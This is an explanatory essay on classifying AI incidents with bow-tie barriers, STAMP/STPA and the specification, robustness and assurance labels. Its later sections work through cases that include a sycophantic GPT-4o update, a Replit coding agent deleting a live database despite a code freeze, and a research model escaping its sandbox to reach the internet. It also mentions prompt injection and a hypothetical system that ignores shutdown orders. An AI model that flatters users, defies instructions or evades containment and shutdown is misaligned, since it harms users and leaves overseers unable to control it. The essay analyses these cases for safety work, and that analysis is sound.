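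People who supervise automation are the hardest to classify. A driver who watches a self-steering car looks like a barrier, because the driver can notice the car's mistakes and brake. But some cars need correction so often that the driver is doing part of the steering. Sklet mentions an older method, the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, that distinguishes *control* barriers, which direct wanted energy, from *safety* barriers, which stop unwanted energy. A driver who corrects the steering every few minutes is closer to a control barrier. If that driver looks away, the lapse may itself start the crash.

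How often a protection is needed gives a rough way to decide whether its failure is a cause or a failed barrier. IEC 61511 grades a protection needed only occasionally by its probability of failure on demand, but grades one that works continuously by its dangerous failures per hour. A rate per hour goes into the formula as an initiating frequency. So if the car can drive for months without help, the driver's inattention is a barrier failure, and if it needs help on every trip, inattention can be an initiating cause. Cases between those extremes require judgement, which should not rest on the manufacturer's description of the driver as a "backup". A barrier also has to be fast enough. Where the car hands over control less than a second before impact, as US regulators found in many Autopilot crashes, the driver has no realistic chance to complete the three steps, and a record that lists "inattentive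 driver" as the failed barrier would include a protection the car never had.

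## Arguments for counting a missing safeguard as a cause

Under the rules for drawing bow-tie diagrams, a missing safeguard never counts as what starts an accident. Some safety researchers reject those rules, and there are good arguments for the assurance category that don't rely on the but-for test.

### Different remedies

Performance standards and testing reduce the errors that AI systems make, but Hoffmann points out that they do not help the people who are supposed to catch those errors. If a database merged AI failures with failures of human oversight, policymakers could put all their effort into better models and never notice the oversight failures.

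Hoffmann's example of NarxCare shows how different the remedies can be. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not make them. But many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some states the police can search its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with chronic pain have struggled to get medicine they need. A more accurate score would help some of these patients, but it wouldn't make frightened doctors more willing to overrule it, which would probably take a change in the law.

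Oversight also needs research of its own, because the obvious remedies don't always work. Hoffmann reports that explaining a system's output, which many people expect to reduce over-reliance, has sometimes increased it. Teaching people about AI has mixed results too. Those who know little about it tend to rely on it more, while those who know a lot may distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate.

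*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes system factors, such as training data, from contextual factors, such as the web pages an agent reads. If a factor could fit either category, the paper recommends the one that best helps people find a remedy. For example, if a web page contains hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the agent's developer could filter its inputs better, and the company using the agent could block the page.

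This is a sensible way to investigate one incident but a poor rule for counting many. The developer and the company have different remedies, so a coder working for the developer and one working for the company could categorize the same incident differently.

A separate field for the state of the safeguard would serve the purpose better than the assurance code does. In a set of 100 incidents that all began with a model's error, for example, a human reviewer might have missed the error in 40, while the other 60 had no reviewer. An assurance code on all 100 records would show policymakers that oversight needs work, whereas the separate field would show that 40 operators need to find out why their reviewers missed the error and 60 need to decide whether to have reviewers at all.

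One argument for counting a missing safeguard as a cause is that people may read the table of causes and skip everything else. If so, the editors could publish the two tables side by side. The argument also doesn't show that a missing safeguard is a cause, because something can remedy a problem without its absence having caused it, as is usually true of aspirin and headaches.

### Accidents as failures of control

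Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as controlling how a whole system behaves. In this model, accidents happen when that control is inadequate, so missing feedback is as much a cause as a broken part.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) supports this view with accidents in which no component failed. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. The leg sensors normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. In another case, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When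 customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device, and tow trucks had to pull the cars ashore.

STAMP represents a system as a set of control loops. A *controller* (a person or a program) takes *control actions* to keep a *controlled process* within safe limits, and receives *feedback* about the process. The controller chooses its actions using a *control algorithm* (for a person, procedures and judgement) and a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist is a controller, dispensing is the controlled process, blocking an order is a control action, and a warning from the dose checker is feedback. If the checker goes offline unnoticed, the pharmacist's process model is wrong, because the pharmacist still takes silence to mean that the dose is safe.

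Leveson and Thomas say that there are exactly four ways for a control action to be unsafe:

| Unsafe control action | Example in the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take an action that the situation requires | Nobody blocks the 5 mg order |
| The controller takes an action that is dangerous in the situation | The pharmacist blocks a correct order for an urgent heart medicine |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pharmacist blocks the order after the patient has left |
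| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | A hold on suspicious orders expires before anyone reviews them |

Analysts use this list in a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for possible accidents in advance. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the wrong tablets leaving the shop.
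2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. Take each control action in turn and ask how it could be unsafe in each of the four ways.
4. Work out why that might happen. The controller might break down, follow a bad procedure, obey an unsafe command from another controller, or have a false picture of the situation because feedback was wrong, late or missing. A correct action might also have no effect, as when a dispensing machine ignores a cancellation.

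A sister method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies the same model to accidents that have already happened.

STPA has no separate category for barriers. The handbook's main example is an aircraft's braking system, and its unsafe control actions include both the automatic controller's failure to brake after landing and the crew's failure to switch off that controller when the brakes malfunction. The analyst records both in the same form. An unsafe control action stays on the list even if there is a backup, because the backup might not work. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction*, a study of computer-aided diagnosis, likewise allows for unsafe control actions by either the clinician or the AI system.

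### STPA applied to a coding agent

Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI systems. Simon Mylius applied it to a coding agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed an imaginary AI company, based on public documents from real ones, whose engineers use an agent to write code. The three controllers in its control structure are the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent.

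One unsafe control action is a shutdown order that the safety staff send too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. This could happen without anything breaking. The staff might see the need to act but have to wait for the company's decision process, or the warning might exist somewhere in the system but reach them late or not at all.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against bow-tie diagrams, partly because these assume a clear triggering event, and people may lose control of an AI system gradually. Using another method, they describe how a company could remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, grant more and more exceptions to its permissions, and keep the same review requirements as the amount of code grows. Each decision might be reasonable, but together they would weaken all the safeguards at once.

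These findings show that looking for broken parts isn't enough. They don't show that any real company has these problems, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A bow tie could also represent most of what they found. The agent's harmful output would be the threat, the late shutdown would be a failed barrier, and the slow decision process would be a degradation factor. Gradual drift fits less neatly, but it still only weakens the safeguards, and there must be some error for them to miss.

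Another of their patterns is harder to classify. As the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, its work becomes the standard by which reviewers judge its later work. A systematic mistake by the agent could therefore weaken the check meant to catch it. In a bow-tie diagram, this would be a barrier that isn't independent of its threat, but someone classifying the failure would struggle to separate the fault from the failed check.

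### Why STAMP doesn't support the three categories

If STAMP is right, missing control is a cause of accidents. But then specification and robustness failures are also control problems, so the categories of specification, robustness and assurance no longer separate different kinds of failure.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) goes through the control loop of an AI system with a human controller and lists what could go wrong in each part. In one scenario, the controller believes that training has optimised the system for goal X, but the reward specified a slightly different goal, X′, and testing couldn't reveal the difference. This is a specification failure. In another, conditions have changed since training and the controller doesn't know it, which is a robustness failure. The paper classifies both as flaws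 in the controller's process model. Both also fit CSET's definition of an assurance failure, since people who are wrong about what a system is doing can't adequately control it.

A coder who followed STAMP would therefore have to give the assurance code to almost every incident. Such a coder would do better to drop the three labels and record which part of the control loop went wrong: the control algorithm, the process model, the controlled process, or the sensors and actuators that connect them. Readers would learn much more from that than from the "assurance" label.

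However, the coder would need to know the control structure, which news reports rarely describe in full. Carlucci and colleagues expect that, even with good information, analysts using the same sources would draw different structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to let other people check an analyst's judgements. That is reasonable for an investigation, but totals based on those judgements would be hard to compare.

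### Errors that everyone expects

A company that uses a machine learning system usually knows the system will make some mistakes. On one view, this makes the mistakes part of normal operation, and the abnormal event is the decision to run the system without a check. Similarly, if a builder leaves the roof off a house and the carpets get wet, people blame the builder rather than the rain.

The arithmetic can make this argument very persuasive. Suppose the pharmacy chain's model reads 20,000 prescriptions a day and makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 100,000. That is 0.2 dangerous mistakes a day on average. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in t days is

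1 − e^(−0.2t)

which is 18% for one day, 86% for ten days and 99.8% for thirty. A manager who turned the model on without a dose checker couldn't have known which patient would get the wrong dose, but could have predicted that somebody would within the month.

This is a serious challenge to the bow tie's treatment of missing monitors. That treatment relies on imagining a model that gives only correct outputs, but nobody sells such a model, so the chain had to choose between a fallible model with a checker and one without.

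Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) take a similar but broader view in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They draw on Charles Perrow's normal accident theory (1984), which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend closely on one another. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore prefer to study the properties of a system that make accidents likely, instead of looking for a root cause.

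A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how this might apply to an AI system. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which also hit her. The taxi then began a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, but it had not detected the woman underneath and dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved, or by keeping a safety driver in a vehicle that was still under development. Cruise could have expected its software to misjudge some crash, even though hardly anyone would have predicted this exact sequence of events, and either precaution would have covered many different misjudgements.

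Treating an expected error as mere background has two problems. First, people can change a model's error rate, unlike the rain. Second, if the vendor cut dangerous misreadings by 90%, overdoses would also fall by about 90%, whether or not the pharmacies had checkers.

Safeguards also fail at predictable rates. If the chain's checker normally misses 10% of dangerous doses, another miss is no more abnormal than another misreading. So the argument works for a check that somebody left out, but not for one that was there and failed. The assurance category includes both. Leaving out a check is also not always wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy mention that during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the operators' confusion.

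There is still a good reason to record certain decisions. If a company deployed a model knowing roughly how often it made dangerous mistakes, and chose not to check the model's work, that choice helped cause the resulting harm by any ordinary standard. A coder can record who made the choice, when, and what they knew. An assurance code includes none of this, and a coder could apply it equally to a company that had taken every reasonable precaution.

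### Systems that people can't correct

The arguments so far concern safeguards that somebody could have added, but sometimes a system's design prevents anyone from correcting it in time. It then seems wrong to speak of a missing safeguard. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the Cruise taxi started its manoeuvre "essentially instantly". The remote assistance team had no time to assess the situation, so a bigger or better trained team would have made no difference.

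Barrett and colleagues explain that speed matters because if an AI system acts faster than its human controller can react, the controller has to predict what it will do, and people may not be good at predicting a complex system. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to report. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

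A system might also resist correction. Barrett and colleagues describe one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its goals. It might even ignore a shutdown order by treating the sender as an impostor. They suggest that it may be impossible to build an effective control structure for some very advanced systems, in which case the analysis would be useful for persuading people not to build them.

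The best argument for keeping something like the assurance category is probably that being impossible to stop can be a dangerous property of a system. Flammable cladding on a tower block is similar. It doesn't start fires, but if a small kitchen fire spread up the outside of a building in minutes, any inquiry would name the cladding as a cause rather than class it as a missing safeguard, like an absent fire extinguisher.

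Even so, the inquiry would record separately how the fire started. A trading program that acts in microseconds does no harm as long as it makes the right trades, so its speed explains how a bad trade became a disaster but not why it made the bad trade. A program may also be too fast for a human supervisor but not for an automatic limit on its losses, so it would be more useful to record how much time passed between the first sign of trouble and the harm, and how much time the safeguard needed to work. For the late handovers in the Autopilot crashes, those two figures would explain the problem better than the word "assurance".

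Resistance to correction differs from a missing safeguard because the system takes an action. If it disables its own stop control, that action is part of the sequence that produces the harm, and a coder can record it as a specification failure.

Barrett and colleagues also describe systems that people could stop but won't. A company may know that it should take a system offline but depend on it for revenue, or hospitals may rely on it too heavily to do without it. This dependence is a fact about the organisation rather than the system. A narrow category for incidents in which nobody could have intervened in time would be useful, but the CSET category also includes incidents in which people ignored warnings or didn't read the logs.

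### Blaming the overseer

Coders who count missing oversight as a cause often shouldn't start by asking who should have been watching, though that is usually the next question. The US regulator NHTSA uses the term *automation complacency* for the combination of too much trust in a system and the human tendency to lose attention while monitoring it. As Hoffmann explains, people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and NHTSA found that the manufacturers' own design choices were partly responsible for drivers' complacency. It may be true that a driver wasn't paying attention, but most people might do the same after two uneventful hours in that car.

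Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can take the blame for an automated system they had little power to control, which protects the system and the company that made it. An assurance code is less likely than a human error code to shift blame onto the operator, because it doesn't identify a person. But a coder who writes "nobody intervened" without saying whether anyone could have done so invites readers to blame whoever was there.

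Repetition makes this worse. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, reports that people typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents in large complex systems to human error. This repeated finding has convinced many people that such systems have a "human error problem". Repeated entries for missing assurance in a database could have the same effect, even if coders had inferred most of them from the harm.

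Hindsight also changes how people see behaviour that used to be acceptable. RoSPA's *Accident and incident investigation lessons from rocket science* gives the example of workers who take a short cut across a vehicle route hundreds of times without anyone being killed. Their managers may even have rewarded them for saving time. After an accident, people call the short cut the cause. Written rules don't fully solve this, because they may describe work that nobody does. A 2019 article in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, published by Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, distinguishes "work as imagined" from "work as done". A pharmacy's manual may require a pharmacist to check every order, but if 400 orders arrive each hour, the pharmacist can't check them all, and a coder who judges the pharmacist only by the manual will find a failure on every shift.

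Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that finding a human error should begin an investigation, not end it. He also warns that large psychological labels hide more than they explain. "Assurance" is a similarly large label, though not a psychological one. Dekker's criticism also applies to the alternative, because he denies that accidents have a root or primary cause. The term "initiating cause" is therefore safe only if it means where the sequence began, not the factor that mattered most.

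Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators in "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" (2009). They made the related criticism that investigators tend to find the kinds of causes their accident model leads them to look for. A coder whose form has a category for assurance will find missing assurance, an analyst using STAMP will find inadequate control, and an engineer using a bow-tie diagram will find failed barriers. None of them can use their own findings as evidence that they chose the right model.

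CAST tries to avoid blame by examining why and how an accident happened, not who was responsible. But *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for recording what groups of AI agents do, notes that courts, insurers and regulators also need to know who was responsible and to what degree. Incident records may therefore be used in arguments about blame, whatever the coders intended. So a record of failed oversight should include what the overseer could see, how much time they had, whether they had the power to stop the system, and how often the same lapse had happened before without harm. If the pharmacist had dismissed fifty false warnings that week, replacing the pharmacist probably wouldn't prevent the next overdose.

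## Real incidents coded both ways

In March 2018, two people died five days apart in crashes involving automated cars. In both crashes, the software made a mistake and the person who was supposed to be watching the road didn't react in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both but included the software's mistake in the official cause of only one. A coder who copied the two official causes into a database would therefore give similar accidents different labels.

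Those crashes and three later incidents involving language models can each be coded in two ways. The first uses the specification, robustness and assurance labels. The second records an initiating cause and the state of each barrier (held, failed, bypassed, absent or unknown). A barrier is "bypassed" if somebody deliberately switched it off, and a missing barrier counts as "absent" only if people had reason to expect it before the incident.

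### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat as its operator. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It mostly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

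The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman in the car's path required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the software held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

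The operator had been streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

The initiating cause is the software's failure to predict the woman's path. By the NTSB's figures, the car was still about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on braking, so a correct prediction even then would have let it stop in time. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

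Four barriers could have stopped the crash or made it less severe:

- The operator failed. NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it if she had been paying attention.
- Volvo's automatic emergency braking was bypassed. The car came with it, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.
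- A second operator was absent. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, although other companies, such as Cruise, used two.
- Hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision was absent, because Uber had designed the software not to do it.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but it is still good evidence that the bypassed barrier mattered.

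Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In a bow tie diagram, reviewing them would be a degradation control, because it helps keep the operator attentive but can't stop the car.

NTSB's statement of probable cause names one cause, the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path appears only in the findings. One finding suggests this is because the system was still under development and people expected it to fail, so the danger depended on the safeguards around it.

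A coder who started from the probable cause would choose assurance, while one who started from the sensor log would choose robustness, since the software couldn't handle someone crossing in an unexpected place. Assurance is the weaker choice on a strict reading, because it requires that people *could not* adequately monitor or control the system, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator probably could have.

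The public facts are unusually complete and include a second-by-second log of what the software predicted, but coders could still disagree about which safeguards to expect. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road and keep their hands near the wheel, so the operator's failure counts as a failed safeguard under almost any norm. Whether to count the second operator and Volvo's braking is less certain. The NTSB found no federal safety standards for such systems, and Arizona didn't review test plans for safety. A coder who counted only legal requirements would therefore probably omit both, while one who counted industry custom and the car's normal equipment would include them. Both coders would still record the same initiating cause.

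### The Tesla crash in Mountain View

On March 23, Autopilot was steering a Tesla Model X toward a fork on a highway in Mountain View, California. The car moved left into the paved area between the highway and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died of his injuries. An earlier crash had wrecked the cushion in front of the concrete that was meant to absorb the energy of an impact, and nobody had repaired it.

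NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives a probable cause with two parts. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and the driver didn't respond because he was relying too heavily on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The report lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as a contributing factor, and says the broken crash cushion contributed to the *severity* of his injuries.

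The two investigations put similar things in different places:

| | Tempe | Mountain View |
|---|---|---|
| Software's mistake | Findings only | Probable cause |
| Person's inattention | Probable cause | Probable cause |
| Weak measures to keep the person attentive | Contributing | Contributing |
| Physical protection out of action | Findings only (Volvo's braking) | Contributing to severity (crash cushion) |

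The difference in the first row has two possible explanations. First, Uber was paying its operator to watch an experimental system, whereas the Tesla driver was a customer using a publicly sold product. Second, Autopilot actively steered towards the barrier, while Uber's software stayed in its lane and failed to react, and people are less inclined to call an omission a cause. But in both crashes, the software first made a mistake that would cause a collision, and then the person who should have corrected it didn't do so in time.

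"Probable cause" is therefore an unreliable guide to the initiating cause. The NTSB chooses it to explain an accident and prevent others, which doesn't require choosing the same kind of factor every time. All six of its recommendations after Tempe concern safety plans and the oversight of testing. None concerns how the software predicts where people will go, though Uber had already changed that by the time the report came out. A coder who used the probable cause alone would record a software failure in Mountain View and none in Tempe.

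A barrier analysis of the Mountain View crash starts with the steering error. The driver was the barrier, and he failed. Tesla's attention monitoring was a degradation control because it was meant to keep the driver ready to act, and it failed too. The crash cushion was a mitigation barrier, and "absent" describes it better than "failed" because it was already inoperable when the car reached it.

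Its absence probably mattered a great deal. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had hit the same cushion at more than 75 mph, and its driver had survived without major injuries (Insurance Journal, 2019). The comparison isn't exact, because the cars and the angles of impact may have differed. The Highway Patrol hadn't reported the damage, and the state transportation department had systemic problems with repairs. The NTSB considered these problems serious enough to send the state a separate recommendation while still investigating the crash.

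None of the three labels covers the crash cushion, so a record using only those labels would leave out a protection that might have saved the driver's life. Robustness fits the steering error, and a coder might add assurance for the weak attention monitoring. But the database field is for factors "within AI system", and a crash cushion beside a highway isn't part of one.

A record of the crash alone would also give a misleading picture of the driver. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same place days before, and he had corrected it in time. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times. In those near misses, he was a barrier that held. But they make his role in the crash harder to classify, because the more often he had to correct the steering there, the closer his lapse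 comes to being an initiating cause.

NTSB has published the speed, the Autopilot settings and the state of the cushion, but nobody can be certain what the driver was doing in his last seconds, so NTSB called the game the *likely* distraction. The attention monitoring entry depends most on the choice of norm. NTSB judged the monitoring ineffective, but a coder who required a breach of a written rule would have to find that rule before recording a failure. The entry for the cushion could change too. If the state had allowed itself two weeks for repairs, a cushion still missing on the eleventh day would not have breached the state's own standard.

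### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company thinks it happened. During training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened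 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is a clear specification failure because the training rewarded agreement more than the company wanted. The company's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The main barrier was OpenAI's review before launch, which had the power to stop the release. Its first step, detection, partly worked. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. Nothing prevented it from acting on the warning, so the review failed at the decision step.

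The trial with users was also a weaker check than it appeared. It partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to the training rewards, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well. The trial used other measures, such as which of two responses people preferred and how they used the product, but flattery could improve those as well.

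The second barrier was mitigation after the launch. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see from early use that something was wrong. They reduced much of the effect that night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The barrier held, although it couldn't protect people who used the model over the weekend.

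Under a strict reading of the definition, assurance doesn't apply here, because staff monitored the system in operation and corrected it within days. A coder might still add it after reading that the tests had missed the problem. OpenAI's list of six improvements would encourage this, because every item concerns testing, approving releases or communicating with users, and a reader who inferred the cause from the remedies would blame poor testing. But in its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to refine the training itself.

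OpenAI is the only public source on what happened inside the company during this incident. Its account omits the weights of the reward signals, the test scores and the number of testers who had doubts, so outsiders can't check whether the thumbs-up signal caused most of the damage.

The absence of a sycophancy test is the entry that depends on which norm the coder applies. OpenAI's procedures didn't require one in April 2025, so a coder who judged the company by those procedures wouldn't record it as missing, but a coder who thought the company should test for anything its Model Spec discourages would. By May, OpenAI had promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. If the same thing happened again, the test would be a missing expected safeguard by the company's own standard, but the specification failure would be the same.

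### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent issued several consequential commands without needing approval for each one.

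The initiating cause is the agent's decision to run the deletion. This account doesn't show why the agent did so. It may have misunderstood the freeze, lost track of an earlier instruction or treated the deletion as a step towards finishing its task. A coder could call the decision a specification failure because the agent did something its user didn't intend. If a long or unusual session had confused the agent, the coder could also call it a robustness failure.

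The agent's disobedience is already the basis for the specification code, so adding an assurance code for it would count the same fact twice. The assurance code would need some further fact, such as a stop button that didn't work. Many coders would still be tempted to add it, because the user gave clear instructions and couldn't control the agent.

A code freeze is often a barrier in a team of human programmers, because a colleague who forgets about it will usually stop when reminded. In this incident, the freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, so it could work only if the agent noticed that a command broke the freeze and decided not to run it. The instructions depended entirely on the component that failed, so someone coding the incident shouldn't count them as an independent barrier. If the platform had enforced the freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the database,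 the agent couldn't have deleted anything from it, even if it ignored every instruction.

There was no approval step for each command, which would have been an independent barrier, at least if the user read the commands before accepting them. There was also no effective separation between the agent and the live data, since the agent was able to delete the database. Backups would be a mitigation barrier, but a coder working from this account alone should mark them "unknown" rather than "absent", because the coder doesn't know whether Replit had any.

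Kumar and colleagues establish four facts: the deletion, the freeze, the repeated instructions and the lack of approval for individual commands. These are enough to identify what started the loss but not to explain the agent's behaviour.

A change of norm would affect the approval step most. People use coding agents partly to avoid approving every command, so in mid-2025 a coder could argue that nobody expected such a step and leave it out. If it became standard for agents to ask before deleting anything permanently, the same lack of approval would be an absent safeguard. A coder could also argue that the norm was already old, because many software teams kept experimental tools away from live databases long before coding agents existed. The coders could then openly discuss whether an agent counts as an experimental tool, whereas with a bare assurance label they might not realise that they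 disagreed.

### The OpenAI model that reached the internet

On September 20, 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access. It was supposed to work offline with a stored copy of the web, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* covers *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 18 post on safeguards for its most capable models. According to the EconoTimes report, the model exploited a configuration error, monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

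Under the rule for threats, the initiating cause is the model's attempt to get out. That attempt would have succeeded immediately if there had been no network restrictions, and the configuration error would have done nothing if the model had never tried. The network restrictions are a barrier that failed. The configuration error, though it was the mistake OpenAI had to fix, is the degradation factor that defeated them.

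The records are more useful if coders keep "bypassed" for barriers that people deliberately switch off, as Uber did with Volvo's braking. A coder might prefer to use the word for OpenAI's restrictions too, because the model found a way round them, but OpenAI wanted the restrictions to work, and the two situations need different remedies.

The next barrier worked only in part. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped the training run, so a slower barrier did work.

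Of the five incidents, this one fits the assurance definition best, because the model kept running for more than two hours after the company had a warning, and the automatic controls hadn't stopped it. But "could not be adequately monitored or controlled" contains two claims, and only the one about control is clearly true. A coder might also code the incident under specification if the model was pursuing something its designers didn't want. That depends on whether the model understood that the internet was off limits or had merely found a source of information that worked, and the reports cover the gap in the restrictions more than the model's reasons.

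OpenAI responded mostly with safeguards. EconoTimes reports that the company now trains its research models without live internet access, tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to escape, and monitors everything its most capable research models do. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output also stops if that system becomes unavailable. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before employees or the public can use the models.

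OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the post lists model alignment beside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, so the company still aims to change what its models try to do. But the measures for the research stage, where this incident happened, are nearly all about containment. That may be sensible, because a better barrier can stop many kinds of unwanted behaviour that nobody has yet learned to train away. But this focus isn't evidence that weak barriers made the model look for a way out. There is also reason for caution about new safeguards, because OpenAI had already improved its security after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that those improvements proved insufficient.

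OpenAI made it easier than usual to tell which safeguards people had reason to expect. The company said its safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and "that monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded." Both expectations predate the incident. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, so a coder can record that the network restrictions failed and the detection worked without deciding what a reasonable company should do.

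How a coder classifies the delay in stopping the model depends more on the norm. Without a time limit published before the incident, a coder can say that the automatic stop failed but not that the later stop was too slow. Coders can use OpenAI's 35 seconds as a standard for future incidents but shouldn't apply it retroactively to September. The source of the norm may also change. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. If the state wins, some of what OpenAI now does by choice could become a legal requirement.

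Nearly all the public facts about the model's actions come from OpenAI, either directly or through news reports. They are fairly detailed about the barriers but include little about the initiating cause.

### The five codings compared

A coder who reads the assurance definition loosely could apply it to all five incidents. A strict reading clearly fits only the September 2026 case and perhaps Replit, because in the two crashes and the sycophantic update, people could have intervened in time or did intervene. The number of incidents coded under assurance could therefore be anything from one to five, even if coders agree on what happened.

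Changing the norm alters which safeguards count as expected in every case, but it doesn't alter the initiating cause in any of them:

| Incident | Initiating cause | Barriers and their state | Likely three-part codes | Entry that depends most on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Software fails to predict a pedestrian's path | Operator: failed. Volvo's braking: bypassed. Second operator: absent. Braking to soften impact: absent | Robustness, assurance or both | Second operator and Volvo's braking |
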